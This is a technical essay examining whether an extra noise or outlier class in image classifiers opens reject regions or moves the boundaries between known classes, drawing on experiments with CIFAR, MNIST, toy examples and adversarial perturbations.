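### Is the gain real?

Across the 50 runs on the full training set, the accuracies had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.36 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is therefore

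√(0.46²/50 + 0.36²/50) ≈ 0.08 points

The gain of 0.62 points is more than seven times its standard error, so random variation between training runs cannot plausibly explain it. The loss of 0.25 points in one subset is about 1.1 times its standard error of 0.23, so it could easily be due to chance.

The calculation covers only variation between runs. All the runs used the same 10,000 test pictures, and 0.62 points is 62 of them, so the gain might differ somewhat on a new test set. Fan and Yezzi also used test accuracy to compare types and amounts of noise. If they chose the final settings that way, the reported gain is probably a little too high.

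Another concern is that adding noise images changes how the network trains, regardless of what the images show. With batches of 128, one epoch takes about 390 weight updates for 50,000 images and about 585 for 75,000. Fan and Yezzi say they followed the example's default settings. If those included training for 40 epochs, the network with a noise class got 50% more updates, and MathWorks had already noted that the example's network would benefit from further training.

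However, the extra updates don't amount to extra training on real pictures. The network is still trained on each photograph 40 times, and an average batch now contains about 85 photographs instead of 128. The loss is averaged over the batch, so once the network classifies noise easily, each update has only about two-thirds of its former effect on how the network handles photographs. This roughly cancels the increase in the number of updates.

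Some side effects would remain. With fewer photographs per batch, the updates are more erratic, which sometimes helps a network generalise. The default settings include weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update to make the network less likely to memorise its training images, so 50% more updates would mean more shrinking.

These effects could explain why noise helped more on small subsets. If Fan and Yezzi kept the number of noise images at 25,000, a network training on a quarter of the photographs got three times as many updates as it would have without noise. But the dissertation's wording suggests they scaled the noise down with the subset, in which case the number of updates rose by 50% at every subset size.

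The number of updates is unlikely to explain the whole gain in accuracy, because adding solid colours or mixed noise would also have increased the number of updates, but accuracy fell in those cases. It could still explain part of the gain. Training without noise for the same number of updates would show how much, but Fan and Yezzi do not report such a run.

### What the experiment shows about boundaries

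The network chose better among the known classes, so the boundaries moved relative to some test pictures. Fan and Yezzi did not measure where the boundaries were, so the direction of the movement is unknown. In an ideal network, the boundary between two known classes would not have moved.

Fan and Yezzi used probability as a substitute for distance, assuming that the closer a picture is to the centre of a class, the higher the probability the network gives that class. In all twelve subsets, networks trained with noise gave the correct class a slightly higher probability on the pictures they misclassified, by 0.06 to 0.78 points. If the assumption holds, those pictures ended up closer to the centre of the correct class.

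The assumption is doubtful, since Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 far from all the training data. Training with noise raised average confidence on correctly classified pictures in seven subsets and lowered it in five, although Fan and Yezzi describe the networks trained this way as generally more confident.

Fan and Yezzi tested no unfamiliar images, so the experiment provides no evidence about detecting them. The classifier labelled few test pictures as noise, which shows that the reject region mostly excluded ordinary photographs. That number would be near zero whether the region closely surrounded the known classes or lay far from them.

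### Fan's follow-up experiments

In the dissertation, Fan suggests that random noise may be unnecessary when the classes differ strongly, especially for larger networks. For classes that are hard to tell apart, such as aircraft models or bird species, Fan tried harder outliers with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In each epoch, the procedure alters random noise until the current network confidently classifies it as one of the known classes, then labels the result as noise and trains the network on it.

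Accuracy rose from 85.30% to 85.54% on aircraft, from 96.13% to 97.01% on flowers and from 79.08% to 79.91% on birds. Fan calls the improvement marginal. The results come without standard deviations, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to chance.

Fan also tested real images as the extra training data. The network had to classify the first half of a dataset's categories, and Fan trained it on either those categories alone or all of them. With a pretrained network and a low learning rate, adding the other categories raised accuracy from 63.59% to 68.93% on aircraft and from 85.74% to 86.34% on indoor scenes. The gains were often much larger for networks trained from scratch. The added categories roughly double the number of images, and therefore the number of updates, so this comparison has the same weakness as the noise experiment.

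### Pure noise with ordinary labels

Zada, Benou and Irani (2021), in *Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, also trained classifiers on pure noise, but without an extra class. They gave each noise image the label of a known class, such as "frog". They mainly wanted to help with datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others.

A common remedy for such datasets is to show the network the rare classes' images more often, but it then tends to memorise them. Zada and colleagues replace some of the repeats with fresh noise. For a class with n images, where the largest class has n_max, the chance of replacement is

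(1 − n/n_max) · δ

If δ is one third and the largest class has 5,000 images, a class with 50 images gets noise about 33% of the time, and the largest class gets none.

They offer two explanations for why this might work. Noise makes the updates for rare classes more varied, which discourages memorising. A noise image also contains no clue to its label, so the network learns from it only to expect the rare classes more often than they appear in the photographs.

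Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, repeated the experiments with their own code. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, repeating images from the smaller classes gave 83.22% accuracy, and replacing some of the repeats with noise raised it to 85.04%. Both networks got the same number of updates because the noise took the place of other images, so extra updates cannot explain the gain here.

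The method needs a modified form of batch normalization, the step that rescales a network's features using their average and spread in the current batch. Noise produces very different features from photographs, so mixing them in a batch distorts the rescaling. Zada and colleagues therefore rescale noise and photographs separately. With standard batch normalization, Lee and Lee got 81.81%, which is worse than using no noise. The MATLAB example has no batch normalization, so Fan and Yezzi's network probably avoided this problem.

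Both teams also tried noise on the full CIFAR-10 training set, where all classes are the same size. Zada and colleagues used one noise image for every four photographs and report gains of 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% on CIFAR-100. These gains were in addition to those from AutoAugment, a strong method for varying the training photographs. Every class received the same amount of noise, so the gains cannot come from correcting for rare classes.

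Lee and Lee's results on the full set depended on the network. Noise raised the accuracy of a large WideResNet from 87.16% to 88.57%, but the accuracy of a smaller ResNet-32 fell from 86.51% to 86.19%. Lee and Lee give no standard deviations, and the drop is small enough to be chance. Still, noise helped only the larger network, which is the opposite of what Fan's remark about larger networks would suggest.

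These results support the idea that pure noise can improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. They don't directly confirm that a noise class helps, because the noise was labelled with known classes. They also fit poorly with Fan and Yezzi's explanation, because noise labelled "frog" extends the frog region into the empty space instead of shrinking it.

Lee and Lee also plotted the features of noise images and photographs just before the output layer. The noise formed a single cluster apart from all ten classes, even in a network that had never trained on noise. Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances, but this one gives no evidence that noise lies between the classes, where Fan and Yezzi wanted it.

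## Does an extra class move the boundaries between the other classes?

An extra class can take over the space between two known classes without moving the surface where those two classes tie. The idea that noise pushes the known classes apart could therefore mean several things:

- A reject region opens between two classes, so that some inputs between the cats and the dogs now count as neither.
- The tie surface between two classes, which is the set of inputs where their logits are equal, moves to a new place.
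- The training images end up farther from the nearest decision boundary.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) defines an image's margin as the length of the smallest change that alters its label. Adding a reject region tends to make margins smaller. If the logits of the known classes don't change, the extra class can only take inputs away from the cat region, so the boundary nearest to a cat photograph either stays where it is or gets closer. The distance from the photograph to the nearest input labelled "dog" can still grow. If boundaries shifted towards the centre of each class, as Fan and Yezzi hoped, margins would shrink.

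### Why the extra logit cancels out

Softmax divides the exponential of every logit by the same sum. In the ratio of two classes' probabilities that sum cancels, which leaves

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

The extra logit appears only in the sum, so it doesn't affect this ratio. With the earlier logits of 2 for cat and 1 for dog, raising the extra logit from 0 to 5 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.64 to 0.047 and of "dog" from 0.24 to 0.017, but "cat" remains 2.72 times as probable as "dog".

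Each known logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's features h(x), so the tie surface between classes i and j consists of the inputs for which

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · h(x) + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0

If an engineer freezes a trained classifier and trains only the output for the extra class, the logits of the original classes don't change. The surface where two of those logits are equal therefore stays in place, regardless of the number or appearance of the outliers. The extra class can cover the parts of this surface where its own logit is higher than the other two, but it cannot move the surface.

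The boundary between known classes moves only if training on the outliers also changes those classes' logits. Retraining the known classes' output weights can tilt or shift the boundary a little within the existing feature space, but changing the shared features can reshape it much more.

A training step on an outlier lowers the leading known class's logit the most, which shrinks that class's lead at the outlier and moves the tie surface closer to it. If only the output weights are being trained, an outlier exactly on the tie surface doesn't move the surface, because the step changes both classes' weights by the same amount. Outliers in the middle of the gap are therefore good at opening a reject region but move the tie surface little, while a set of outliers mostly on one side can pull the surface toward that side.

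The pull also fades once the model confidently assigns an outlier to the extra class. The probabilities of "cat" and "dog" are then both near zero, so further training on that outlier barely changes either logit. With noise, this happens early in training because noise is so easy to recognise.

### A worked example on a line

Suppose each picture were a single number. Classes A and B are normally distributed with means of −3 and 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The extra class is uniform noise between −10 and 10, so its density is 0.05 everywhere in that range. All three classes have equal weight in training.

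An ideal classifier gives each number the label with the highest weighted density. Without the noise, the boundary between A and B is at 0. With it, class B wins only where its density is above 0.05:

(1/√(2π)) · exp(−(x − 3)²/2) > 0.05

This holds when x is within 2.04 of 3, that is, between 0.96 and 5.04. By symmetry, class A wins between −5.04 and −0.96. The single boundary at 0 has become two, at −0.96 and 0.96, with a reject region between them.

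The tie point between A and B is still at 0. At x = 0.5, an ideal two-class network gives B a probability of 0.953 and A a probability of 0.047. With the noise class, the probabilities are 0.256 for B, 0.013 for A and 0.731 for noise. B is about 20 times as probable as A in both cases.

The centre of class B is now 2.04 units from its nearest boundary, down from 3. The nearest number labelled A is now 3.96 units from that boundary, up from 3.

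The effect of an extra class on the boundaries between the others depends on how far apart the classes are and how heavily the noise is weighted. In the table, a noise weight of 5 means that the noise has five times the weight of one known class.

| Class centres | Noise weight | Reject region between the classes | Outer limits of the classes | Share of each class rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
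| −3 and 3 | 1 | −0.96 to 0.96 | ±5.04 | 4% |
| −3 and 3 | 5 | −2.03 to 2.03 | ±3.97 | 33% |
| −1 and 1 | 1 | none | ±3.04 | 2% |
| −1 and 1 | 5 | −0.03 to 0.03 | ±1.97 | 18% |

(The earlier loss formula weighs the outliers against all the known classes together, so weights of 1 and 5 correspond to λ = 0.5 and λ = 2.5.)

For the well-separated classes, the gap is not worth having if no unfamiliar inputs ever arrive. The two-class network mislabels 0.13% of each class. Adding the noise class cuts this to about 0.004%, but the network then rejects 4% of each class. Half of the rejected numbers lie on the outer side of their class, where there was no risk of confusing A with B.

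A gap opens between the two known classes only if the noise is denser at their midpoint than either class is. With equal weights, each class centre must be more than 2.04 from the midpoint, so in this example the noise separates only classes that were already easy to tell apart. Classes centred at −1 and 1 overlap so much that the two-class network mislabels 16% of the examples, and nearly all of these errors remain after the noise class is added.

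The amount of outlier data also appears to involve a trade-off in real networks. *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (2018) reports that an extra class much larger than the others raises the error on new images, and that a very small one does not make the network more resilient.

In this example, the ideal classifier rejects inputs only within the range of the noise. Beyond 10, the noise has zero density while class B still has a very small one, so the classifier labels the number 12 as B.

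### Where noise lies among images

In the one-dimensional example, nearly a tenth of the noise falls in the reject region between the two classes, but in the space of CIFAR-size images, random noise almost never falls between two photographs.

When the 3,072 colour values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a uniformly mid-grey picture has every value at 0.5. The squared distance of a random value from 0.5 averages 1/12, so the squared distance of a whole noise image from mid-grey averages 3,072/12 = 256, which makes the distance about 16. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.13, so about 95% of noise images lie between 15.7 and 16.3 units from mid-grey. They form a thin shell, even though the corners of the space are almost 28 units away.

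By the same calculation, the average squared distance from any other picture to a noise image is 256 plus the squared distance from that picture to mid-grey, so noise images are roughly 16 units or more from any given picture. If two photographs are 20 units apart, the point halfway between them is 10 units from each, which is closer than it is to practically any noise image an engineer will generate.

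The distance between the noise and the photographs doesn't guarantee that the reject region will stay away from the photographs, because a network extrapolates and the region could in principle spread inwards from the shell until it reached them. But the network can reduce its loss more easily by using the differences between neighbouring pixels. Two neighbouring values in uniform noise differ by 1/3 on average, and the mean difference over all the horizontal neighbours in a noise image has a standard deviation of only about 0.005. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually much more alike. A photograph with a mean difference of 0.05 would be nearly 60 standard deviations below the noise average.

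A network that relied on this roughness would never reject anything on the straight line between two photographs. In a blend of a cat photograph and a dog photograph, the difference between two neighbouring pixels is a weighted average of the two original differences, which partly cancel if they have opposite signs. The blend is therefore never rougher than the rougher of the two photographs. The path from cat to dog stays on the photographic side of the boundary with noise and crosses the tie surface between "cat" and "dog" without entering a reject region.

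A deep network can learn other features too, but once roughness separates the noise from the photographs, learning them barely reduces the loss. Experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that networks tend not to learn features they don't need to separate the classes. They trained a network on points with 100 coordinates whose two classes differed in only one direction. The median margin, or distance to the decision boundary, was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 when the search for the boundary could use any of the other 99. The network's classifications therefore depended mainly on the feature that distinguished the classes.

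Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 use both coarse and fine detail to tell the classes apart. When they removed the fine detail from the training images, a new network trained on them became nearly insensitive to changes in that detail. A few extra epochs on the filtered images had the same effect on a network already trained on the original images. A noise class could therefore indirectly move the surface where two known classes score equally. If the network learns to treat fine detail as a sign of noise, it may rely on that detail differently when it compares cats with dogs. They did not train a network with an extra class, so this effect is speculative, and it is unclear whether it would help or hurt.

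One can also make the noise harder to recognise. Hein and colleagues, who used noise for uniform-target training, generated half of it at random and the other half by shuffling the pixels of training images. They then blurred all of it to add coarser structure and stretched the contrast back to the full range. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels much more alike, so the classifier can less easily recognise the noise by its roughness.

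### Penalising the volume of the known classes

Turner's (2018) blog post *Open-Category Classification* proposed shrinking the known classes' regions without giving the network examples of the unknown. Turner objected to training a network to recognise an "unknown" class because the unknown is not a compact set and "unknown" describes the state of the classifier's knowledge rather than a kind of object. Turner argued that an ordinary cat classifier has a simple boundary but labels far too large a region as cat, and that the aim should be to find the smallest simple region that contains the cat pictures.

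Turner measures the space with a quantity V:

V = (number of inputs not classified as unknown) / (number of all inputs)

Training would minimise the usual loss plus a penalty for complexity and a penalty that increases with the volume V. The complexity penalty is meant to stop the region from shrinking to a contorted shape around the individual training images. If new cat pictures fell outside the region, the usual loss would push the boundary outwards to include them. Commenters under the post considered multiplying the loss by the volume penalty instead of adding it, but rejected this because a classifier could then reduce the total to zero by calling everything unknown.

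V is easy to calculate for a small decision tree. If the input is one grey pixel with 256 possible values, and the tree labels values from 0 to 127 "dog" and higher values "unknown", V is 128/256, or one half. With a neural network and full-size images, there are too many possible inputs to count one by one.

Turner doubted that the obvious shortcut, classifying random images and counting how many get a known label, would reveal much beyond whether a class extends indefinitely in arbitrary directions. The same doubt applies to a noise class. In uniform noise, every possible picture is equally likely, so the share of noise images that get a known label is an estimate of V, and training the network to reject them is a way of reducing V by random sampling.

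A rough calculation supports Turner's doubt. If a CIFAR-10 network rejects all of 25,000 random images, we can be about 95% confident that V is below 0.012%. But that share of the input space could contain more than 10^7,394 pictures, enough to include every natural photograph of that size and all the images between them. Training on noise can therefore bring V very close to zero without affecting the boundaries where photographs lie.

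Turner preferred to compress the images first. An autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise each image in a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from them, would map the images into a smaller space, where both the classifier and the volume penalty would operate. Turner expected nearly all of a region's volume to lie close to its surface. For example, if 10,000 points are scattered evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the point closest to the centre is typically 0.9905 away from it. One could therefore estimate a region's volume by probing inwards from outside until the classifier first returned a known label, and ignoring the interior.

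The number of probes still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the compressed space needs enough dimensions to keep unfamiliar pictures from landing on the known classes. Turner suggested first testing the volume penalty on input spaces small enough to enumerate, but the post includes no such experiment.

### Reject regions in the plane

Surrounding the known classes with outliers is easy in two dimensions. Vernekar and colleagues drew two classes from round normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They counted every point more than 3 standard deviations from both centres as unfamiliar, so the known classes occupied two discs of radius 3. The classifier was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 500 units.

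They tried two sets of training outliers, one close around the discs and one spread evenly over a square from −50 to 50 on each axis. With each set, they compared a reject class with uniform-target training. The test outliers always came from the whole square.

| Training outliers | Uniform-target training | Reject class |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the classes | Many distant points still get high confidence | Rejects the test outliers |
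| Across the whole square | Separates familiar from unfamiliar points | Separates familiar from unfamiliar points |

When the outliers were close to the classes, the networks had to extrapolate over most of the square, and only the reject class extrapolated well. Networks of other sizes and networks with sigmoid units instead of ReLUs behaved similarly, although the sigmoid networks gave high confidence to fewer distant points.

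The theorem about far-away confidence explains the difference. Uniform-target training can keep confidence low far from the data only where classes tie exactly for the steepest slope, whereas a reject class works as long as its slope is steeper than the others. The network is then still extremely confident, but it correctly predicts "none of the known classes".

The reject region here includes the space between the discs, so a gap does open. However, the arrangement is very favourable to this result. The discs are 14 units apart at their closest, and a strip of that length and the width of a disc covers 0.84% of the square. About 84 of 10,000 outliers spread evenly over the square therefore land in it. Among images, practically no random noise lands in the corresponding region.

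Surrounding the known classes with outliers is also hard to automate. Vernekar and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces artificial examples, to create outliers close to these classes. Even on two-dimensional data and after much tuning, the outliers lacked variety and covered only part of the region around the classes.

*Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates partial coverage with two moons, a standard toy problem in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. Outliers placed along the boundary between the crescents opened a reject region there, but the rest of the plane was still divided between the two known classes. A compact cluster of outliers beside one crescent had little effect. Only outliers spread around both classes produced a reject region that covered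 most of the empty space.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish keyboards from porcupines in photographs, with cups and skyscrapers in an extra outlier class, and then tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. The extra class worked for detecting bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class.

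### Signs of change inside image networks

Abbasi and colleagues also trained extra classes on images. For CIFAR-10, they used photographs from CIFAR-100, leaving out categories that overlapped with the known classes, and even blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes. Each blend paired a photograph with its nearest neighbour from another class, as measured by the features of a trained network. The blends therefore lie exactly where random noise is missing. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the networks gave these results:

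| Outliers | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra class | 90.53% | none | 9.47% |
| Blends | 90.38% | 1.55% | 8.07% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 88.58% | 5.69% | 5.73% |
| Both | 86.65% | 8.74% | 4.61% |

With CIFAR-100 outliers, the network rejected 569 of the 10,000 test images. It made 374 fewer errors and gave 195 fewer correct answers than the network without an extra class. If the known logits had not changed, about two-thirds of the rejected images would have been former errors, although errors made up less than a tenth of all answers. That high share would be expected if the reject region covered parts of the tie surfaces, since misclassified images often lie near them. But the networks were retrained, so some images may have moved from one known label to another, and their number cannot be determined from the totals.

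Fan and Yezzi's network assigned at most about 5 in 10,000 test images to its noise class. The network was different and weaker, but the contrast with extra classes trained on photographs is so large that the type of outlier is probably the main reason. Unlike a class trained on photographs, one trained on noise mostly does not border the known classes.

Abbasi and colleagues plotted the class regions in flat cross-sections of the input space around individual test images. One axis of each plot followed an adversarial direction, chosen because a small change along it fools the classifier, and the other followed a random direction. In these cross-sections, the extra class occupied areas that the ordinary network had wrongly assigned to known classes.

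Abbasi and colleagues also compared the features in each network's last convolutional layer, reduced to three dimensions for plotting. CIFAR-100 photographs were mixed in with the CIFAR-10 classes in the ordinary network but formed a separate group in the network with an extra class. Training on outliers had therefore changed the shared features, which is necessary for reshaping the surfaces where two known classes tie. But they didn't measure where those surfaces were or how far they were from the training images.

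### An extra logit that wins far from the data

An ordinary reject class may win far from the training data, as it did in the plane, but nothing guarantees it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* introduced PreLoad, a method that builds the guarantee into the formula for the extra logit. The known logits keep their usual form, but the extra logit is a weighted sum of the squares of the last layer's features, and all its weights must be positive:

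z_{K+1}(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · hᵢ(x)² + b, with every wᵢ > 0

A made-up network has one feature h, a known-class logit of 5h and an extra-class logit of 0.1h² − 5. At h = 10 the logits are 50 and 5, so the network predicts the known class by a wide margin. At h = 100 they are 500 and 995, so it predicts the extra class. The logits cross between these values, at about h = 51.

The general argument follows the same pattern:

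1. Scale an input by a growing factor t. In a ReLU network, each feature eventually becomes a straight line in t.
2. The known logits are weighted sums of the features, so they grow at most in proportion to t.
3. If at least one feature keeps growing, its square grows in proportion to t². Squares are never negative and all the weights are positive, so no other feature can cancel this growth.
4. The extra logit therefore overtakes every known logit, and the extra class's probability approaches 1.

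The theorem covers almost every direction, provided the network meets a condition similar to the one Hein and colleagues needed for their result. If no feature keeps growing, the known logits stay bounded, so no known class's probability can get arbitrarily close to 1. This weaker guarantee holds for any kind of network with this extra logit.

PreLoad doesn't change the difference between the logits of two known classes, so it doesn't directly move the surface where they are equal. Far from the data, the extra class has the highest logit, even on that surface.

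The researchers trained PreLoad and an ordinary extra class on the same 300,000 small web photographs as outliers. They made far-away inputs by multiplying images of uniform noise by 10,000. They also tested both methods on six sets of images within the normal pixel range, most of them real pictures and the rest noise. They used the reversed FPR95, which is the share of familiar images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The figures are averages over five runs.

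| Known classes | Far away, ordinary extra class | Far away, PreLoad | Normal range, ordinary extra class | Normal range, PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Clothing | 53.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

PreLoad detected the far-away inputs perfectly on all five datasets. The ordinary extra class was erratic. Its result for CIFAR-10 was 20.0% with an error bar of 20.0 points. Assuming the error bar is a standard error, this matches five runs in which one failed completely and four were perfect. Chance seems to have determined whether the extra logit had the steepest slope in each run.

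On images in the normal range, the two methods performed about equally well, though PreLoad did slightly worse on handwritten digits. The guarantee applies to inputs that produce very large features, which an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 may never do. As Pearce and colleagues argued, unfamiliar photographs often produce unusually weak features, and the squared terms are smallest when features are weak. For such photographs, PreLoad must rely on what the network learned from its training outliers, just as an ordinary extra class does.

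## Does a gap open between classes of images?

Researchers study the decision regions of a CIFAR-10 network by slightly changing a picture's pixel values and checking which label the network gives the result. They can't draw the regions, which fill a space of 3,072 dimensions. Small random changes rarely alter the label, so researchers usually calculate a change that will. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and a person often can't tell them from the originals.

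If a gap has opened between the classes, a cat photograph should usually be slightly closer to the nearest boundary than in an ordinary network, but farther from the nearest picture the network labels "dog". Most experiments don't measure either distance; they only count how many altered pictures fall in each region.

### A task with three pixels

*Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* (Roos, 2020) begins with images small enough for a computer to check the whole input space. Each image has three grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. A "down ramp" is a pixel of 2/3 followed by one of 1/3, and an "up ramp" is the reverse. A ramp can occupy the left two pixels or the right two, which makes four ideal images. Roos produced training images by adding a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to each pixel of these and clipping the result to the allowed range.

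The input space is a cube, so Roos could run the network on a grid of points throughout it and plot the labels. Trained without outliers, a small convolutional network classified the ramps almost perfectly after three epochs. Its "up" and "down" regions filled the cube, although genuine ramps occupy only about 0.2% of it, and in many places the "up" region came close to genuine down ramps.

Roos then replaced half the training images with uniform noise, labelled as an extra class. The two ramp regions shrank until they fitted tightly around the genuine ramps, and the extra class covered the rest of the cube. The network was accurate on ramps early in training but was still improving after 30 epochs, which suggests that most of the training went into tightening the regions.

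Both distances changed as expected if a gap opens. An ideal down ramp and an ideal up ramp in the same position are 0.47 apart, so a boundary halfway between them is 0.24 from each. If the regions fit the genuine ramps exactly, changing one pixel by slightly more than 0.05 moves an ideal ramp into the extra class, but moving it into the other ramp's region takes a change of 0.40.

Noise works here because relatively few noise images can cover a cube densely. If the epochs contained 1,000 images, as in the run without noise, the network trained on about 15,000 noise images, and the nearest one to a typical point in the cube would be about 0.02 away. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the standard size for handwritten digits, equally dense coverage would take about 25^784 noise images, a number with 1,096 digits.

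### Handwritten digits

Roos next used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. All the networks had eleven outputs. The baseline networks trained only on digits, and Roos never saw one of them use the eleventh output. For the others, half of the training images were outliers of one or more types:

- uniform noise
- averages of two digits from different classes
- shuffled digits, which Roos made by cutting a digit into square tiles, from 1 to 14 pixels wide, and rearranging them

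Roos trained 30 networks on each of the seven possible combinations of the three types, plus 30 baselines, for a total of 240. All eight versions were about 99% accurate on ordinary test digits, with the baseline slightly ahead at 99.23%. Roos attributes the difference to the tighter regions of the other networks, but those networks also trained on half as many digits, which could explain it too.

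Roos shifted every pixel of a digit up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction increased the baseline network's error, and clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1. For each of 1,000 digits per baseline, Roos searched for the smallest shift that changed the label the baseline assigned. This shift was most often near 0.2, and more than 80% of the shifts were below 0.4. Most of the altered digits were noisy but still readable.

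Roos then gave perturbed digits to the other networks, at shifts from 0 to 1:

| Outliers used in training | Digits mistaken for a different digit |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Nearly all at the largest shift |
| Uniform noise | Slightly fewer than the baseline |
| Averaged digits | Few at shifts up to about 0.6, then more |
| Shuffled digits | Few at shifts of about 0.5 or more |
| Averaged and shuffled digits | Almost none at any shift |

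The networks avoided these mistakes mostly by rejecting the digits rather than reading them correctly. The best networks assigned nearly all digits shifted by more than 0.1 to the extra class, including many that a person could easily read. That might be acceptable for a system that can pass doubtful digits to a clerk, but it would be a serious problem where ordinary images are often noisy.

Roos computed the perturbations on the baseline network, so they reflect the baseline's boundaries. Another network's boundaries lie elsewhere, so some of the improvement could come merely from testing on a different network. But the noise-trained networks were also trained separately, with an extra class and half as many digits, and they did little better than the baseline. Most of the improvement therefore depends on which outliers the extra class contains.

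The test also used a single-step method, which calculates one direction and moves the digit along it, so it cannot search for a route around the reject region. Roos says the approach still needs testing with stronger search methods and with photographs.

### Why averaged digits worked and noise did not

Most pixels in an MNIST image are almost completely black or white, so the image lies near a corner of the input cube, where every coordinate is 0 or 1. A perturbation moves the image along the faces of the cube towards another corner. Roos points out that averages of two digits mostly lie on those faces, between the corners. Training on them therefore confines the digit regions to the corners. Shuffled digits also lie near corners, and training on them teaches the network that most corners are not digits.

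Each type of outlier works over a different range because of its pixel values. If a digit is purely black and white, a shift of 0.5 produces pixels of 0, 0.5 and 1, the same values as in an average of two such digits. A shift of 1 produces only 0 and 1, as in a shuffled digit.

The averaged digits may have succeeded for a simpler reason. Clean digits contain few grey pixels, while averaged and perturbed digits contain many, so a network could learn to reject any digit with a lot of grey without learning anything about the space between a 3 and an 8. This would also explain why the best networks rejected readable digits at shifts just above 0.1. Roos did not test this.

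Uniform noise also contains a lot of grey, but a network doesn't need the grey to recognise it, because noise has no black background or strokes.

The geometry of high-dimensional space is another reason why noise does little. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each image, they found a small calculated change that altered the label, then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large. Even the largest random changes mostly left the label unchanged, although they made the picture hard for a person to recognise.

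A random change spreads its length over all the dimensions, so in n dimensions a change of length r typically moves a picture by only r/√n in any particular direction. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 dimensions, and √3,072 is about 55. If the boundary is roughly flat, a random change ten times as long as the calculated change typically covers 10/55, or 18%, of the distance to the boundary. Crossing it would take a move of about 5.5 standard deviations.

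Sutton and colleagues also added random noise to the training photographs while keeping their original labels. Accuracy fell sharply, and changes calculated to fool the networks worked about as well as before. A noise class uses noise differently but has the same difficulty, because random images almost never lie in the few directions where another class is very close.

### From digits to photographs

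Abbasi and colleagues tried a similar remedy on photographs. They perturbed test images with five different methods, using a separately trained ordinary network to calculate the changes, and counted how many the extra class rejected. The unrelated images in their training sets were printed letters for MNIST, CIFAR-100 photographs for CIFAR-10, and small ImageNet photographs for CIFAR-100. The ranges cover the five methods:

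| Known classes | Averages only | Unrelated images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55–99% | 5–96% | 77–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5–8% | 13–41% | 25–51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6–18% | 11–44% | 15–47% |

An extra class trained only on averages rejected more than half of the perturbed digits from every method, which agrees with Roos, but it rejected fewer than one in ten perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs. A gap halfway between two photographs apparently helps little against such small perturbations.

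One reason is that photographs contain every shade of brightness, so grey pixels don't distinguish an averaged or perturbed picture from an original. The perturbations were also much smaller. With one method, Abbasi and colleagues shifted each value by 0.2 for MNIST but only 0.03 for CIFAR-10. A shift of 0.03 in 3,072 values moves a picture by at most 1.7 units, while the average of two photographs 20 units apart is 10 units from each. The perturbed picture enters another class's region much closer to the original than the average is, and in a direction that the averages don't cover.

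*Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, gives average error rates that do not count rejecting a perturbed image as an error.

| Known classes | Ordinary network | Unrelated images as outliers | Unrelated images and averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.8% | 42.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.6% | 31.9% | 24.9% |

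The ordinary network in this comparison was also not the one used to calculate the perturbations, so switching networks cannot alone explain the improvement. But on CIFAR-10, the network with both kinds of outliers rejected an average of 41% of the perturbed images and correctly classified 34%, while the ordinary network correctly classified 44%. An ordinary network would therefore have correctly classified some of the rejected images.

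Another test by Abbasi and colleagues comes closer to looking for a gap. They calculated perturbations on the extra-class network itself, moved test images in those directions and recorded which class regions the images entered. The images entered the extra class more often than another known class. When they instead moved an image up to halfway towards its nearest neighbour of the same class, it mostly kept its label.

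These results suggest that the extra class occupies some of the space a perturbed photograph would otherwise cross to reach another class. They don't show how wide that space is, or whether a perturbed photograph can still reach another class without crossing it.

### Searching again after retraining

A network with an extra class can reject every image that fooled an earlier network and still be fooled by many others. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested this by searching for "fooling images", retraining the network and searching again. People cannot recognise these images, but a network confidently assigns them to a known class. The search starts with simple patterns, alters them at random and keeps the alterations that raise the network's confidence in any of its classes.

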